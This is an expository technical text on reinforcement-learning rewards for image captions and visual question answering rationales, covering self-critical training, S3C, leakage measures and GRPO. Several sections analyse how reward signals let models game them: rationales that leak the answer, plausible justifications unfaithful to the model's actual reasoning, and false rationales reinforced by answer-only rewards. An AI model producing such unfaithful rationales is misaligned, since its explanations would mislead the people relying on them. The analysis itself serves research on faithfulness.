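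The choice of reward had a large effect, and training on one metric could lower scores on others. When Rennie and colleagues used METEOR, a metric that also gives credit for synonyms, as the reward, the METEOR score rose from 24.1 to 25.9, but CIDEr fell from 90.9 to 80.5 and BLEU-4 also fell.

*A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) replaced the baseline, the greedy caption's reward, with the average reward of the other samples for the same image. With five samples per image, this further reduced gradient variance and raised CIDEr from 126.6 to 129.6 on the strongest model. On another model, the gain averaged only 0.6 over five runs. Both kinds of baseline are also used to train language models. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes ReMax, which uses the greedy response's reward as its baseline.

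Some current methods compute the baseline by averaging over the whole group of samples, including the one being scored. This breaks the rule that the baseline must not depend on the sampled sentence. But Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that for $G$ samples the result differs from Luo's version only by a factor of $(G-1)/G$. With eight samples, each update is one-eighth smaller, which a larger step size can offset.

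### Rewarding distinctive explanations of birds

In 2016, before most VQA systems with rationales existed, Hendricks and colleagues used REINFORCE to train a system that explains why a photograph shows a particular species of bird. A caption such as "a large bird with a white neck and black back" fits a Western Grebe, but it also fits a Laysan Albatross. A good explanation would mention the grebe's red eye. A loss that scores one word at a time can't capture whether an explanation is distinctive, because that depends on the whole sentence. "Black" and "red eye" each fit several species, but an all-black bird with a bright red eye is probably a Bronzed Cowbird.

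The system first classifies the image, with an accuracy of 84%. A generator then receives the image features and the species $C$ and writes the explanation. Its relevance loss is the usual imitation loss, averaged over $N$ training sentences:

$$L_R = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(s_n \mid I_n, C_n)$$

where $s_n$ is a human sentence about image $I_n$, and $C_n$ is the species in that image.

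For the discriminative reward, the generator samples a sentence $\tilde{w}$, and a separate sentence classifier, which doesn't see the image, guesses the species from the text. The reward is the probability it gives to the correct species, $R_D(\tilde{w}) = p(C \mid \tilde{w})$. Training minimises

$$L_R - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{w}}\big[R_D(\tilde{w})\big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the reward. Hendricks and colleagues used no baseline. Since a probability is never negative, the reward term raises the probability of every sampled sentence, including bad ones, as in the first row of the table above.

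The data consisted of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each with five sentences written by people. The writers were describing the birds rather than explaining a classification. Many descriptions fit several species, and the sentence classifier identified the species from unseen human sentences only 22% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time, so the reward was still informative.

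Hendricks and colleagues compared the full system with four reduced versions. They measured relevance to the image by comparing each output with the human sentences for the same photograph, and relevance to the species by computing CIDEr against all the human sentences about that species. They also ranked the 200 species by how well their sentences matched the output, and recorded the rank of the correct one. Two experienced bird watchers ranked the five versions' explanations for 91 photographs from best (1) to worst (5).

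| Generator's input and training | METEOR | CIDEr, same image | CIDEr, same species | Rank of correct species | Expert rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species only | 27.9 | 43.8 | 42.6 | 15.8 | 2.92 |
| Image only | 27.7 | 42.0 | 35.3 | 24.4 | 3.11 |
| Image and species | 28.1 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 17.7 | 2.97 |
| Image only, with reward | 28.8 | 51.9 | 43.6 | 19.8 | 3.22 |
| Image and species, with reward | 29.2 | 56.7 | 52.3 | 13.1 | 2.78 |

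The reward raised CIDEr against the photograph's reference sentences by 12 points when the generator knew the species and by about 10 when it didn't, although the reward isn't based on comparing the generated text with those references. People who describe a bird probably tend to mention its striking features too.

The expert ranking is weaker evidence. Random ordering would give every version an average rank of 3, so the top version's 2.78 is only modestly better than chance. For the model without the species as input, training with the reward made the average rank slightly worse. The second-place version did not take the photograph as input and produced the same sentence for every bird of a species, so the experts may have mostly judged whether the text suited the species.

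The reward has the same weakness. It depends on the species and the sentence, and the full system gives the generator the species, so the generator could earn a high reward with a stock sentence for each species, without using the image. Only the relevance loss works against this. When Hendricks and colleagues gave the generator a photograph of a Cliff Swallow with the label "Painted Bunting", it described a red belly and a blue head.

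*CapRL++* (2026) uses a related reward for image and video captions. A language model answers multiple-choice questions about the image or video from the caption alone, and its accuracy is the reward. Since the questions are about a particular image or video, a generic caption should receive a lower reward.

### Why this reward trains justifications

Hendricks and colleagues aimed to justify a label, not to give an introspective explanation of how the network reached it. They hoped later systems would explain the internal mechanism.

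Their training objective matches that aim. The relevance loss compares the text with human descriptions, and the reward depends on whether the text identifies the species. Neither measures what influenced the image classifier. The generator receives features from that classifier, but training doesn't reward it for reporting how the classifier used them.

The reward can favour a less faithful explanation. Suppose the classifier recognised a grebe mainly from the water around it. "Because it has a red eye" would earn a high reward, although the eye had played little part in the classification. "Because it is on water" would describe the classifier more accurately but earn little, since many birds swim.

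Training an introspective explanation requires some connection to the process that produced the output. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018) describes such a connection for a network that controls a car. If the controller accelerates because it detects a green light, the explanation should mention the light. The explaining module therefore either reuses the controller's attention map or learns a similar one through an extra loss term. This makes the explanation draw on image regions that affected the car's behaviour, but it doesn't ensure that the text correctly describes the information the controller used from those regions.

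### Attributes that aren't in the picture

A sentence can also fail as a justification if the evidence it cites isn't in the image. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)*, reported that the earlier system described a Pigeon Guillemot as having an "orange beak" when the beak in the photograph was black. They argued that the discriminative loss only weakly requires the named parts to be present. If an attribute is common in a species, a generator can learn to mention it without checking the image.

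*Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) developed their remedy further. The method samples 100 sentences from the earlier system and chooses among them. A program splits each sentence into phrases such as "red beak", and a localisation model finds the best-matching image region for each phrase. A network called the phrase-critic then combines the phrases, regions and matching scores into one score for the sentence. It learns to score each human sentence above an altered copy, in which "red head" might become "black head". The system discards sentences to which the generator assigns very low probability, because the critic alone might favour one that mentions a long neck twice. It then picks the remaining sentence with the highest critic score.

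Human annotators checked the chosen sentences for 2,000 photographs. The share of sentences in which every phrase was correct rose from 52% to 62% in the paper's table, or to 60% in its text. Choosing by the localisation model's raw scores gave about 50%, so the gain came from the critic. The share of correct individual phrases rose only from 76.6% to 78.0%, so either the errors fell in fewer sentences or the chosen sentences made fewer claims.

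Well over a third of the chosen sentences still contained an error. In one case, the critic accepted "red beak" for a bird with a black beak that was holding a red fruit. The critic is also applied only after the generator has been trained, so it doesn't make the generator any less likely to mention an attribute that isn't in the image.

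## Rewarding rationales that make the right answer more probable

Hendricks and colleagues rewarded a sentence when a separate classifier could identify the bird species from it. S3C, by Suo and colleagues, applies a similar idea to VQA but bases the reward on the model's own answers. The model answers each question once without a rationale and once with a rationale it generated added to the input. Training makes the model more likely to generate rationales that raise the probability of the right answer.

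### How S3C computes the reward

S3C starts from a captioning model that joins two pretrained networks, CLIP and the language model GPT-2. CLIP, which was trained to match images with text, turns the photograph into features and stays fixed during S3C's training. A small network maps those features to ten vectors of 768 numbers each, the size GPT-2 uses for words. GPT-2 receives the ten vectors as if they were the first ten words of a text, followed by the words of the question. $Z$ stands for the combined sequence.

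The model writes an answer when the prompt "the answer is" follows $Z$, and a rationale when "the reason is" follows $Z$.

To compute the reward, S3C first uses the answer prompt and records the probability of the correct answer $A$, averaged over the answer's tokens. This is the base answer score, $p^b(A)$. It then uses the reason prompt and generates $K$ candidate rationales by beam search, which extends several partial sentences in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. Suo and colleagues set $K$ to 2. The model doesn't have the correct answer in its input when it writes these candidates. Each candidate $r_k$ then goes back into the model as part of a longer sequence:

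$$[\,Z;\ \text{the reason is};\ r_k;\ \text{the answer is}\,]$$

The average probability of the correct answer after this sequence is the explanatory answer score, $p^r_k(A)$. The gradient of the reward loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L_r = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(p^r_k(A) - p^b(A)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r_k)$$

This has the same form as self-critical training for captions, except that the baseline is the answer's probability without a rationale. In use, S3C writes the rationale first and then answers from the sequence that includes it, so the rationale can influence the answer.

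The total loss adds three imitation terms:

$$L = L_a + L_e + L_{ea} + \lambda L_r$$

$L_a$ is the cross-entropy loss for the correct answer without a rationale, and $L_e$ is the loss for the human explanation. $L_{ea}$ is the loss for the correct answer when a rationale precedes it, and it applies only to questions with human explanations. Suo and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10.

### One update in numbers

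Suppose the correct answer to the question about formal dress is "yes", and the model gives it a probability of 0.40 without a rationale. Beam search returns two candidate rationales. "He is wearing a tie" raises the probability to 0.70, and "he is standing in a room" lowers it to 0.35.

| Candidate | Score with rationale | Minus base score | Divided by $K = 2$ | Times $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
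| "he is wearing a tie" | 0.70 | +0.30 | +0.15 | +1.5 |
| "he is standing in a room" | 0.35 | −0.05 | −0.025 | −0.25 |

The update therefore follows $1.5\,\nabla \log p$ for the tie sentence and $-0.25\,\nabla \log p$ for the room sentence. By comparison, a human explanation has a weight of 1 in $L_e$. In the formulas as Suo and colleagues print them, $L_e$ averages over tokens but $L_r$ doesn't, which would further increase the reward's relative weight.

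The base score shows whether a rationale helps, but it doesn't compare the candidates with each other. If the room sentence had scored 0.60, both weights would be positive, at 1.5 and 1.0, and training would reinforce both sentences. Using the candidates' average, 0.65, as the baseline would have made the weaker sentence's weight negative. The base score also rises as the model gets better at answering. Once the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 without a rationale, no rationale can add more than 0.05, so the reward matters most for questions the model can't yet answer unaided.

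### Training without human explanations

The reward needs an image, a question and a correct answer, but no human explanation. S3C can therefore also train on questions that have no human explanation. Suo and colleagues selected about 90,000 of these from VQA v2.0, leaving out questions with obvious explanations, such as those about numbers and colours. Adding these to VQA-X makes the training set about four times as large. For questions that need outside knowledge, they used another 14,000 from the OK-VQA dataset.

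$L_e$ and $L_{ea}$ don't apply to the added questions, because both need a human explanation. The reward still applies, and the answer loss $L_a$ can too, since these questions have correct answers. The extra data can improve the model through rewards on more rationales and through more answers to imitate. Suo and colleagues did not test these two effects separately.

### What the reward improved

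The VQA-X results below are filtered, meaning that the explanation scores cover only questions that each model answered correctly.

| System | CIDEr | Answer accuracy | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLX-GPT | 110.6 | 83.2 | 73.7 |
| S3C, imitation only | 109.1 | 82.2 | – |
| S3C with the reward | 112.1 | 83.7 | 75.9 |
| S3C with the reward and unlabelled questions | 116.7 | 85.6 | 79.2 |

The full system beat NLX-GPT on all three measures, but the reward alone accounts for a modest part of that. Adding it to the imitation-only version raised CIDEr by 3.0 points and accuracy by 1.5. The unlabelled questions raised CIDEr by another 4.6 points and accuracy by another 1.9. Imitating explanations alone had already raised accuracy from 80.1% to 82.2%, more than the reward did. The imitation-only version has no human rating, so the reward's own effect on how convincing people found the rationales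 is unknown.

Raters also noted what was wrong with unsatisfactory explanations. They marked 17.3% of S3C's and 20.3% of NLX-GPT's as irrelevant to the image, and 18.9% of S3C's and 22.2% of NLX-GPT's as insufficient to support the answer.

On A-OKVQA, where all explanations count whether or not the answer is right, CIDEr was 65.4 for NLX-GPT, 70.6 for S3C without unlabelled questions and 74.4 for S3C with them. In the same order, the human ratings were 46.9, 49.4 and 54.7, and test accuracy was 28.7%, 29.6% and 33.5%. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore came with the unlabelled questions.

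Suo and colleagues also trained models on one dataset and tested them on the other. When trained on VQA-X and tested on A-OKVQA, S3C had a CIDEr score of 45.3 and an accuracy of 18.8%, against 35.4 and 10.4% for NLX-GPT. The gap was smaller in the opposite direction, where S3C had a CIDEr score of 38.6 and an accuracy of 43.8%, against 33.2 and 42.4%. These results show that S3C's gains weren't confined to the wording of one dataset, but they can't isolate the reward's effect because the full system also used unlabelled data.

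### Beam search is not sampling

REINFORCE assumes that the model draws each rationale at random according to its probability. Beam search instead returns the most probable texts it finds, and returns the same ones until the parameters change. Suppose the top two rationales have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.08. Random draws would produce some other rationale 82% of the time, but S3C never scores any of those. If the third most probable rationale is the only one that mentions the tie, the reward can't reinforce it until something else moves it into the top two.

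A baseline leaves REINFORCE's average update unchanged only when the model samples at random. S3C uses two selected texts, for which the baseline terms generally don't cancel, so the base score affects the average direction of training as well as its noise. When both candidates beat the base score, training reinforces the texts the model was already most likely to write.

S3C's update is thus a heuristic for reinforcing helpful rationales among the most likely ones, and it doesn't estimate the gradient of the average reward. The ablation suggests the heuristic works to some extent. Suo and colleagues did not compare it with random sampling, so it is unclear how much performance, if any, it loses.

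### Earning the reward by stating the answer

Suppose another candidate rationale for the photograph is "the answer is yes". With that sentence in the input, the model might give "yes" a probability of 0.98. This would be 0.58 above the base score, nearly twice the tie sentence's margin, even though the sentence cites no evidence, a problem researchers call leakage.

S3C generates its rationale without access to the right answer, so a rationale that leaks an answer may leak the wrong one, which limits the gain. If the rationale stated "yes" 40% of the time and "no" 60% of the time, in line with the model's base probabilities, and the final answer always matched, the right answer's probability would rise by an average of $0.4 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0$. But beam search favours the most likely text, and stating the more likely answer produces a positive average gain. Take a set of yes-or-no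 questions on which the model gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. Stating that answer gains 0.2 when it is right and loses 0.2 when it is wrong, for an average of $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.12$. The reward is positive because the rationale makes an answer the model already favoured more probable. Over many updates, training will also make rationales state the right answer more often, so the model can end up simply answering the question in the rationale.

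*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence that this kind of score strongly favours leakage. It measured how much a rationale raised the log-probability of the right answer to true-or-false text questions, using models trained to answer with and without the rationale. This measure is close to S3C's reward, except that it uses logarithms and a separate scorer. Human-written rationales raised the log-probability by 0.12 on average. A sentence that only stated the answer raised it by 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for a model that would otherwise be guessing between two options. Human-written rationales with that sentence added also scored 0.67.

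A rationale can leak the answer less blatantly than by saying "the answer is yes". In one example from Suo and colleagues, S3C answered "yes" to "Is this a bar?" because "the men are sitting at a bar with drinks in front of them", while the human explanation pointed to drinks on a long countertop and people eating and drinking. In another, S3C answered "no" when asked whether an animal was looking at the camera, because the animal was looking away from the camera. Suo and colleagues displayed six selected examples, which can't show how common this is, and they reported no measure of leakage.

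S3C's loss does not penalise leakage directly. The main restraint is $L_e$, which keeps the model close to human explanations, but it applies to only about a quarter of the VQA training questions, while the reward applies to all of them. Beam search also helps, since a sentence unlike any human explanation will seldom be among the two most probable. $L_a$ helps indirectly, because a higher base score leaves less to gain from a leak. None of these would prevent a leak such as "the men are sitting at a bar", which sounds like something a person would write. $L_{ea}$ may make leakage worse, because it trains the model to use whatever a rationale reveals about the answer.

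### Measuring leakage

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, developed a measure that separates leakage from other help. It relies on a simulator, a second language model that tries to predict the first model's answer $\hat{y}$ from the input $x$, the explanation $\hat{e}$, or both. An explanation leaks if the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone. Hase and colleagues split the explanations into leaking and nonleaking groups. Within each group $g$ of $n_g$ examples, they calculate how much the explanation improves the simulator's accuracy, and then average the two groups equally:

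$$\text{LAS}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\big(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid \cdot\,]$ is 1 if the simulator predicts the answer correctly from the listed inputs and 0 otherwise. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the nonleaking and leaking groups. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy by 30 points, while the other ten lower it by 10 points. The plain average gain is 26 points, but LAS is only 10 because it gives the ten nonleaking explanations the same total weight as the 90 leaking ones.

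The adjustment can change the ranking of systems. On commonsense questions, the simulator predicted one model's answers with 92.3% accuracy using the model's explanations. Its accuracy with human explanations was 90.1%. But the LAS was −1.3 points for the model's explanations and 14.7 for the human ones.

By the simulator's estimate, human explanations leaked about 85% of the time on those questions and about 97% of the time on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. If VQA-X is similar, imitating its explanations will do little to keep leakage low. Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage necessarily bad, since a good reason often makes the conclusion obvious. For example, "He is wearing a tie" suggests the answer "yes" to anyone who can guess the question.

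They also turned the idea into a reward for REINFORCE, with $\alpha$ weighting the two terms:

$$r = \alpha\, p(\hat{y} \mid x, \hat{e}) - (1-\alpha)\, p(\hat{y} \mid \hat{e})$$

When $\alpha = 0.5$, if a simulator gives "yes" a probability of 0.98 after "the answer is yes", with or without the image and question, the two terms cancel and the reward is 0. If the probability after the tie sentence is 0.70 with the image and question and 0.55 without them, the reward is 0.075. Hase and colleagues subtract the probability of the label given the text alone, which is the same kind of quantity that the bird system maximised.

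Training on this reward, which penalises leakage, was unstable. On the commonsense questions, LAS rose from −7.1 to −5.0 for one model but fell from −1.3 to −9.2 for another. A different optimisation method, which replaced the discrete choice of words with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, cut the second model's leakage from 85.6% to 75.2%. Even with that method, only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant.

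Jiang and colleagues point out that LAS is undefined when every explanation leaks the answer, since one group is then empty. On their true-or-false questions, sentences that merely restated the question and answer scored 0.13 on LAS, while human rationales scored 0.02. Their alternative, RORA, uses a small model to find the words that give the answer away. It rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, then trains an evaluator whose predictions shouldn't depend on them. On RORA, human rationales scored 0.115, or 0.119 with the answer appended, and sentences that only stated the answer scored 0.038.

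*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan et al., 2025) masks every mention of a possible answer in an explanation of an image, then measures how strongly the remaining text supports the model's choice over the alternatives. Masking removes only the most obvious leaks of the answer. In one example, a model wrongly answered that a photograph was taken at noon, and its explanation mentioned the sun at its highest point in the sky, which still implies noon after the word itself is masked.

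### What the human ratings measured

Suo and colleagues collected ratings much as e-ViL does and presented them as an evaluation of faithfulness and correctness, but the ratings measure plausibility, as e-ViL's do. For example, "The men are sitting at a bar" is an excellent justification for answering "yes" to "Is this a bar?", regardless of what led the model to that answer.

Leakage may also have raised the ratings. Hase and colleagues had crowd workers rate explanations on a five-point scale. Leaking explanations averaged 2.58 and nonleaking ones 2.44 on the commonsense questions, and 3.21 and 3.02 on the other task. The differences are small, but leakage predicted the ratings better than any other simulator result, including whether the simulator could predict the answer from both the input and the explanation. S3C's lead over NLX-GPT, 79.2 to 73.7, could therefore come partly from rationales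 that state the answer more openly, but we can't tell how much of it does without measuring leakage.

The reward is better evidence of faithfulness than the ratings are. A positive difference between $p^r_k$ and $p^b$ means that adding the text changed the probability of an answer, which neither a human rating nor CIDEr can establish. But S3C tests the effect on the correct answer, which may not be the one the model finds most probable. Suppose the model gives "no" a higher probability than "yes" because it failed to detect the man's tie. "He is not wearing a tie" would accurately describe that mistake, but it would lower the probability of "yes", so training would discourage it. The reward from Hase and colleagues avoids this problem because their simulator predicts the answer the model gave.

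### Related rewards before and after S3C

The same reward had appeared a year earlier in text-only work. In *Rainier*, Liu, Hallinan and colleagues (2022) trained one model to write a statement of knowledge to help a second model answer a commonsense question. They considered rewarding the rise in the correct answer's probability but called this naive, because it ignores whether the prediction changes. It would reward a rise from 0.40 to 0.70, which can correct a wrong answer, as much as a rise from 0.70 to 1.00, which can't. Their reward is close to +1 when the statement corrects a wrong answer and close to −1 when it spoils a right one.

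Rainier also has two safeguards that S3C lacks. One is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for drifting away from the model that imitation produced:

$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(k \mid q)}{p_{\text{imit}}(k \mid q)}$$

Here $k$ is the statement and $q$ the question. If training made "the answer is yes" 100 times more probable than it was after imitation, the reward for that sentence would fall by $4.6\beta$. The other safeguard is that the answering model stays frozen. In S3C, the same model writes and scores the rationales, so it could learn to treat a phrase as a sign of "yes" even if the phrase meant nothing to a reader. Rainier's statements also helped answering models that weren't used in its training, which suggests that the statements contained generally useful information. *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) uses a frozen scorer for rationales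 about images, so that the reward doesn't shift while the model trains.

Before 2025, few other VQA systems used rewards to train models to write rationales. *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning* (2024) used feedback from short answers to build about 65,000 pairs of preferred and rejected rationales, 18,300 of them from A-OKVQA, and trained a model to favour the preferred ones. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) has a name similar to S3C's, but it trains a model to make wrong answers depend less on the image regions that matter most for the right one, and the model writes no rationales.

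Answer probability has since become a common reward for language models that reason at length. *GeneralThinker* (2026) replaces the model's answer with the correct one after each sampled chain of thought and uses the correct answer's log-probability as the reward, much like S3C's feedback step. *RLP* (2025) also keeps the comparison with no rationale, rewarding a short chain of thought by how much it raises the log-probability of the next token in ordinary text. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite questions. To discourage leaks, it penalizes rewrites that make the answer easier for a judge model to predict beyond a set tolerance, which leaves room for useful clarification.

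*Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (Sun, Hua and colleagues, 2025) rewards the joint probability of the rationale and the correct answer under a separate model. It discards sampled rationales that score too far below a reference written by a stronger model. Without that filter, training drifted towards meaningless text. The paper's larger model outperformed a GRPO-trained version by 10.6%. Including the rationale's own probability in the reward discourages odd wording, but a fluent sentence that gives away the answer could still score well.

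*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these rewards on text. The probability of the correct answer, $p(A \mid r)$, equals the average reward over many answers sampled after the rationale, where each correct answer earns 1 and the rest earn 0. Using this probability directly removes the noise of sampling an answer. On mathematics problems with short answers, probability and log-probability rewards both did slightly better than the 1-or-0 reward. The probability reward failed for long answers because the chance of reproducing a whole reference text is almost zero with any rationale. A rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand adds only 0.0001 to the probability but 4.6 to its logarithm. S3C's use of plain probability is therefore reasonable for one-word VQA answers.

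Log-probability rewards worked in every setting Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried, but also shortened the chains of thought early in training. The chains later recovered their length when the answers were short. On tasks with long answers, they stayed very short, and the models did about as well as models trained to answer without a rationale.

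## Rewarding only the answer, and what happens to the rationale

Since 2025, VQA models have commonly learned to reason with a simpler reward than S3C's. The model writes a rationale and then an answer, and a program compares the answer with the correct one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HopChain*, write the reward for a response $o$, when the correct answer is $a$, as

$$R(o, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer in } o \text{ matches } a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

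Many versions also require a fixed format, with one pair of tags around the rationale and another around the answer, so the program can find the answer. The reward is answer-only because it does not depend on the rationale's content.

### Warm-up, then reinforcement learning

Training usually has two stages. In the warm-up, the model imitates reasoning traces (long written solutions, often from a stronger model). Reinforcement learning then rewards the model only for its answer.

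Huang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-R1*, wanted reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length but can't take images as input. They had a vision-language model describe each image in detail, and DeepSeek-R1 solved the problem from the description. They kept the traces that reached the correct answer, filtered out illogical ones with simple rules, and paired the remaining 200,000 with the original images. The word "Wait" occurs 585,719 times in these traces, compared with 2,300 times in 100,000 traces from an earlier dataset. However, when DeepSeek-R1 rechecked a visual detail, it could only reread the description. A model that imitates these traces learns the wording of such rechecks but doesn't necessarily learn to look at the image again.

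After the warm-up, Huang and colleagues trained the model on 10,000 maths questions with images. A response received a reward of 1 if both its format and its answer were right, and 0 otherwise. The warmed-up model tended to write long, incorrect solutions, so they limited responses to about 4,000 tokens at first and 8,000 later. The table gives average accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

| Training | Average length in tokens | Accuracy |
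|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | – | 49.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1,285 | 50.7 |
| Warm-up only | 3,566 | 44.5 |
| Both, with a 16,000-token limit throughout | 3,107 | 47.7 |
| Both, with a rising limit | 2,057 | 55.4 |

The warm-up alone made the model worse, and it helped only when combined with reinforcement learning and the length limits. The traces also mattered, since final accuracy was only 39.8% when the warm-up used the same data without them. None of these figures measure whether the rationales agreed with the answers or with the images.

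A forerunner of this recipe, *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning*, sorted rationales by whether the answer was correct. A warmed-up model wrote 32 responses to each question. From questions that it got right between 25% and 85% of the time, the researchers paired a response with a correct answer, $y_w$, with one whose answer was wrong, $y_l$. They then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which minimises

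$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the warmed-up model, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when $y_w$ becomes more probable relative to $y_l$ than it was under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 74.4% to 75.3%. The method assumes that rationales leading to correct answers are more likely to be accurate. That is reasonable on average, but a false rationale followed by a correct answer still counts as a preferred response.

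### Group Relative Policy Optimization

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for mathematics in text. The usual method at the time, PPO, trained a second network to predict the baseline, typically one about as large as the policy. GRPO needs no such network. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same question and compares each reward with the group's average:

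$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in rollout $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. If the rollouts for a question are all correct or all wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

The model often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, so its probabilities change while the rollouts stay the same. GRPO tracks this change for each token $o_{i,t}$ with the ratio

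$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

where $q$ stands for the image and question, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the rollouts. Each token then has a clipped objective:

$$L_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

The clip function moves any ratio outside $[1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon]$ to the nearer endpoint. GRPO averages $L_{i,t}$ over the tokens of each rollout and then over the group. Training maximises the expected value of this average minus the penalty $\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$.

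At the first update every ratio is 1, so each rollout changes the model as it would in REINFORCE, with the advantage as the multiplier. Clipping matters in later updates. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, as in Vision-R1, and a token had a probability of 0.40 when the model wrote it. The objective stops raising that probability at 0.48 if the rollout's advantage is positive, and stops lowering it at 0.32 if the advantage is negative. The penalty, like Rainier's, discourages the policy from moving away from an earlier model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the one from the warm-up. Some researchers set the penalty's weight $\beta$ to zero.

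With a learned reward model as the scorer, this training raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. When the model sampled several answers to a problem, the most frequent one was correct more often after training, but the chance that at least one was correct didn't rise. *DeepSeekMath* therefore suggests that training mainly made the model more likely to give right answers it could already produce.

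### An example with five rollouts

For the earlier photograph of the man in a tie, the question is whether he is dressed formally, and the correct answer is "yes." The model writes five rollouts.

| Rollout | Rationale | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He is wearing a tie, so he is dressed formally. | yes | 1 | +1.22 |
| 2 | He is wearing a T-shirt, so he is not dressed formally. | yes | 1 | +1.22 |
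| 3 | He is wearing a tie, so he is dressed formally. | no | 0 | −0.82 |
| 4 | He is wearing a T-shirt, so he is not dressed formally. | no | 0 | −0.82 |
| 5 | He is wearing trainers, so he is not dressed formally. | no | 0 | −0.82 |

The average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6} \approx 0.49$. The advantages are therefore $0.6/0.49 \approx 1.22$ for a correct answer and $-0.4/0.49 \approx -0.82$ for a wrong one.

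Rollout 2 misdescribes the man, and its answer contradicts its rationale, yet it gains as much as rollout 1. The true sentence about the tie gains 1.22 in rollout 1 and loses 0.82 in rollout 3, a net gain of about 0.4. The false sentence about the T-shirt gets the same net gain from rollouts 2 and 4. Training on this group therefore does not favor the true rationale over the false one, but it does make the model more likely to answer "yes" after writing that the man is not dressed formally.

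One group of five can mislead by chance. Over many rollouts for the same question, the average advantage of a rationale $r$ is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid r] \approx \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid r) - P(\text{correct})}{\text{std}}$$

If the model answers "yes" 80% of the time after the tie sentence and 30% of the time after the T-shirt sentence, training will favor the tie sentence. An answer-only reward can therefore improve rationales, much as S3C's reward does, but only to the extent that the answer depends on them. If the model answers "yes" equally often whichever rationale it writes, the average advantage is zero for every rationale, true or false.

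### Whether a rationale helps the model answer

Rationales help with some kinds of question and not others. In *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning*, a model trained to answer with or without a rationale averaged 74.4% with one and 72.8% without, before the preference training. The rationale helped most on charts (83.0% against 76.1%) and on visual maths (50.6% against 44.3%), where the model has to calculate. It hurt slightly on reading text in photographs (71.1% against 73.1%) and on scanned documents (81.8% against 82.9%), where the model can often read the answer directly from the image.

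Tian, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, tested how much of a long rationale is useful. They cut off the rationales of three reasoning models, including Vision-R1, at commas, full stops and line breaks, added a sentence to say that time was up, and had the model answer. Accuracy rose over the early part of the rationale and then levelled off. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on looking closely at images, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak, which cancelled most of the benefit of reasoning. In one example, Vision-R1 correctly answered that a photograph showed four white cats when they stopped it after it had listed two, but it counted five when they let it finish the list.

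Tian and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort Vision-R1's errors and found that 55% came from misperceiving the image, 33% from faulty logic and 12% from missing or false knowledge. For most of the perception errors, Vision-R1 gave the right answer at one of the earlier stopping points. They acknowledge that this is a loose measure. A model guessing independently and at random among four options at each of five stopping points would be right at least once 76% of the time. The accuracy curve is stronger evidence because it reflects both the answers that stopping early corrects and those it makes wrong.

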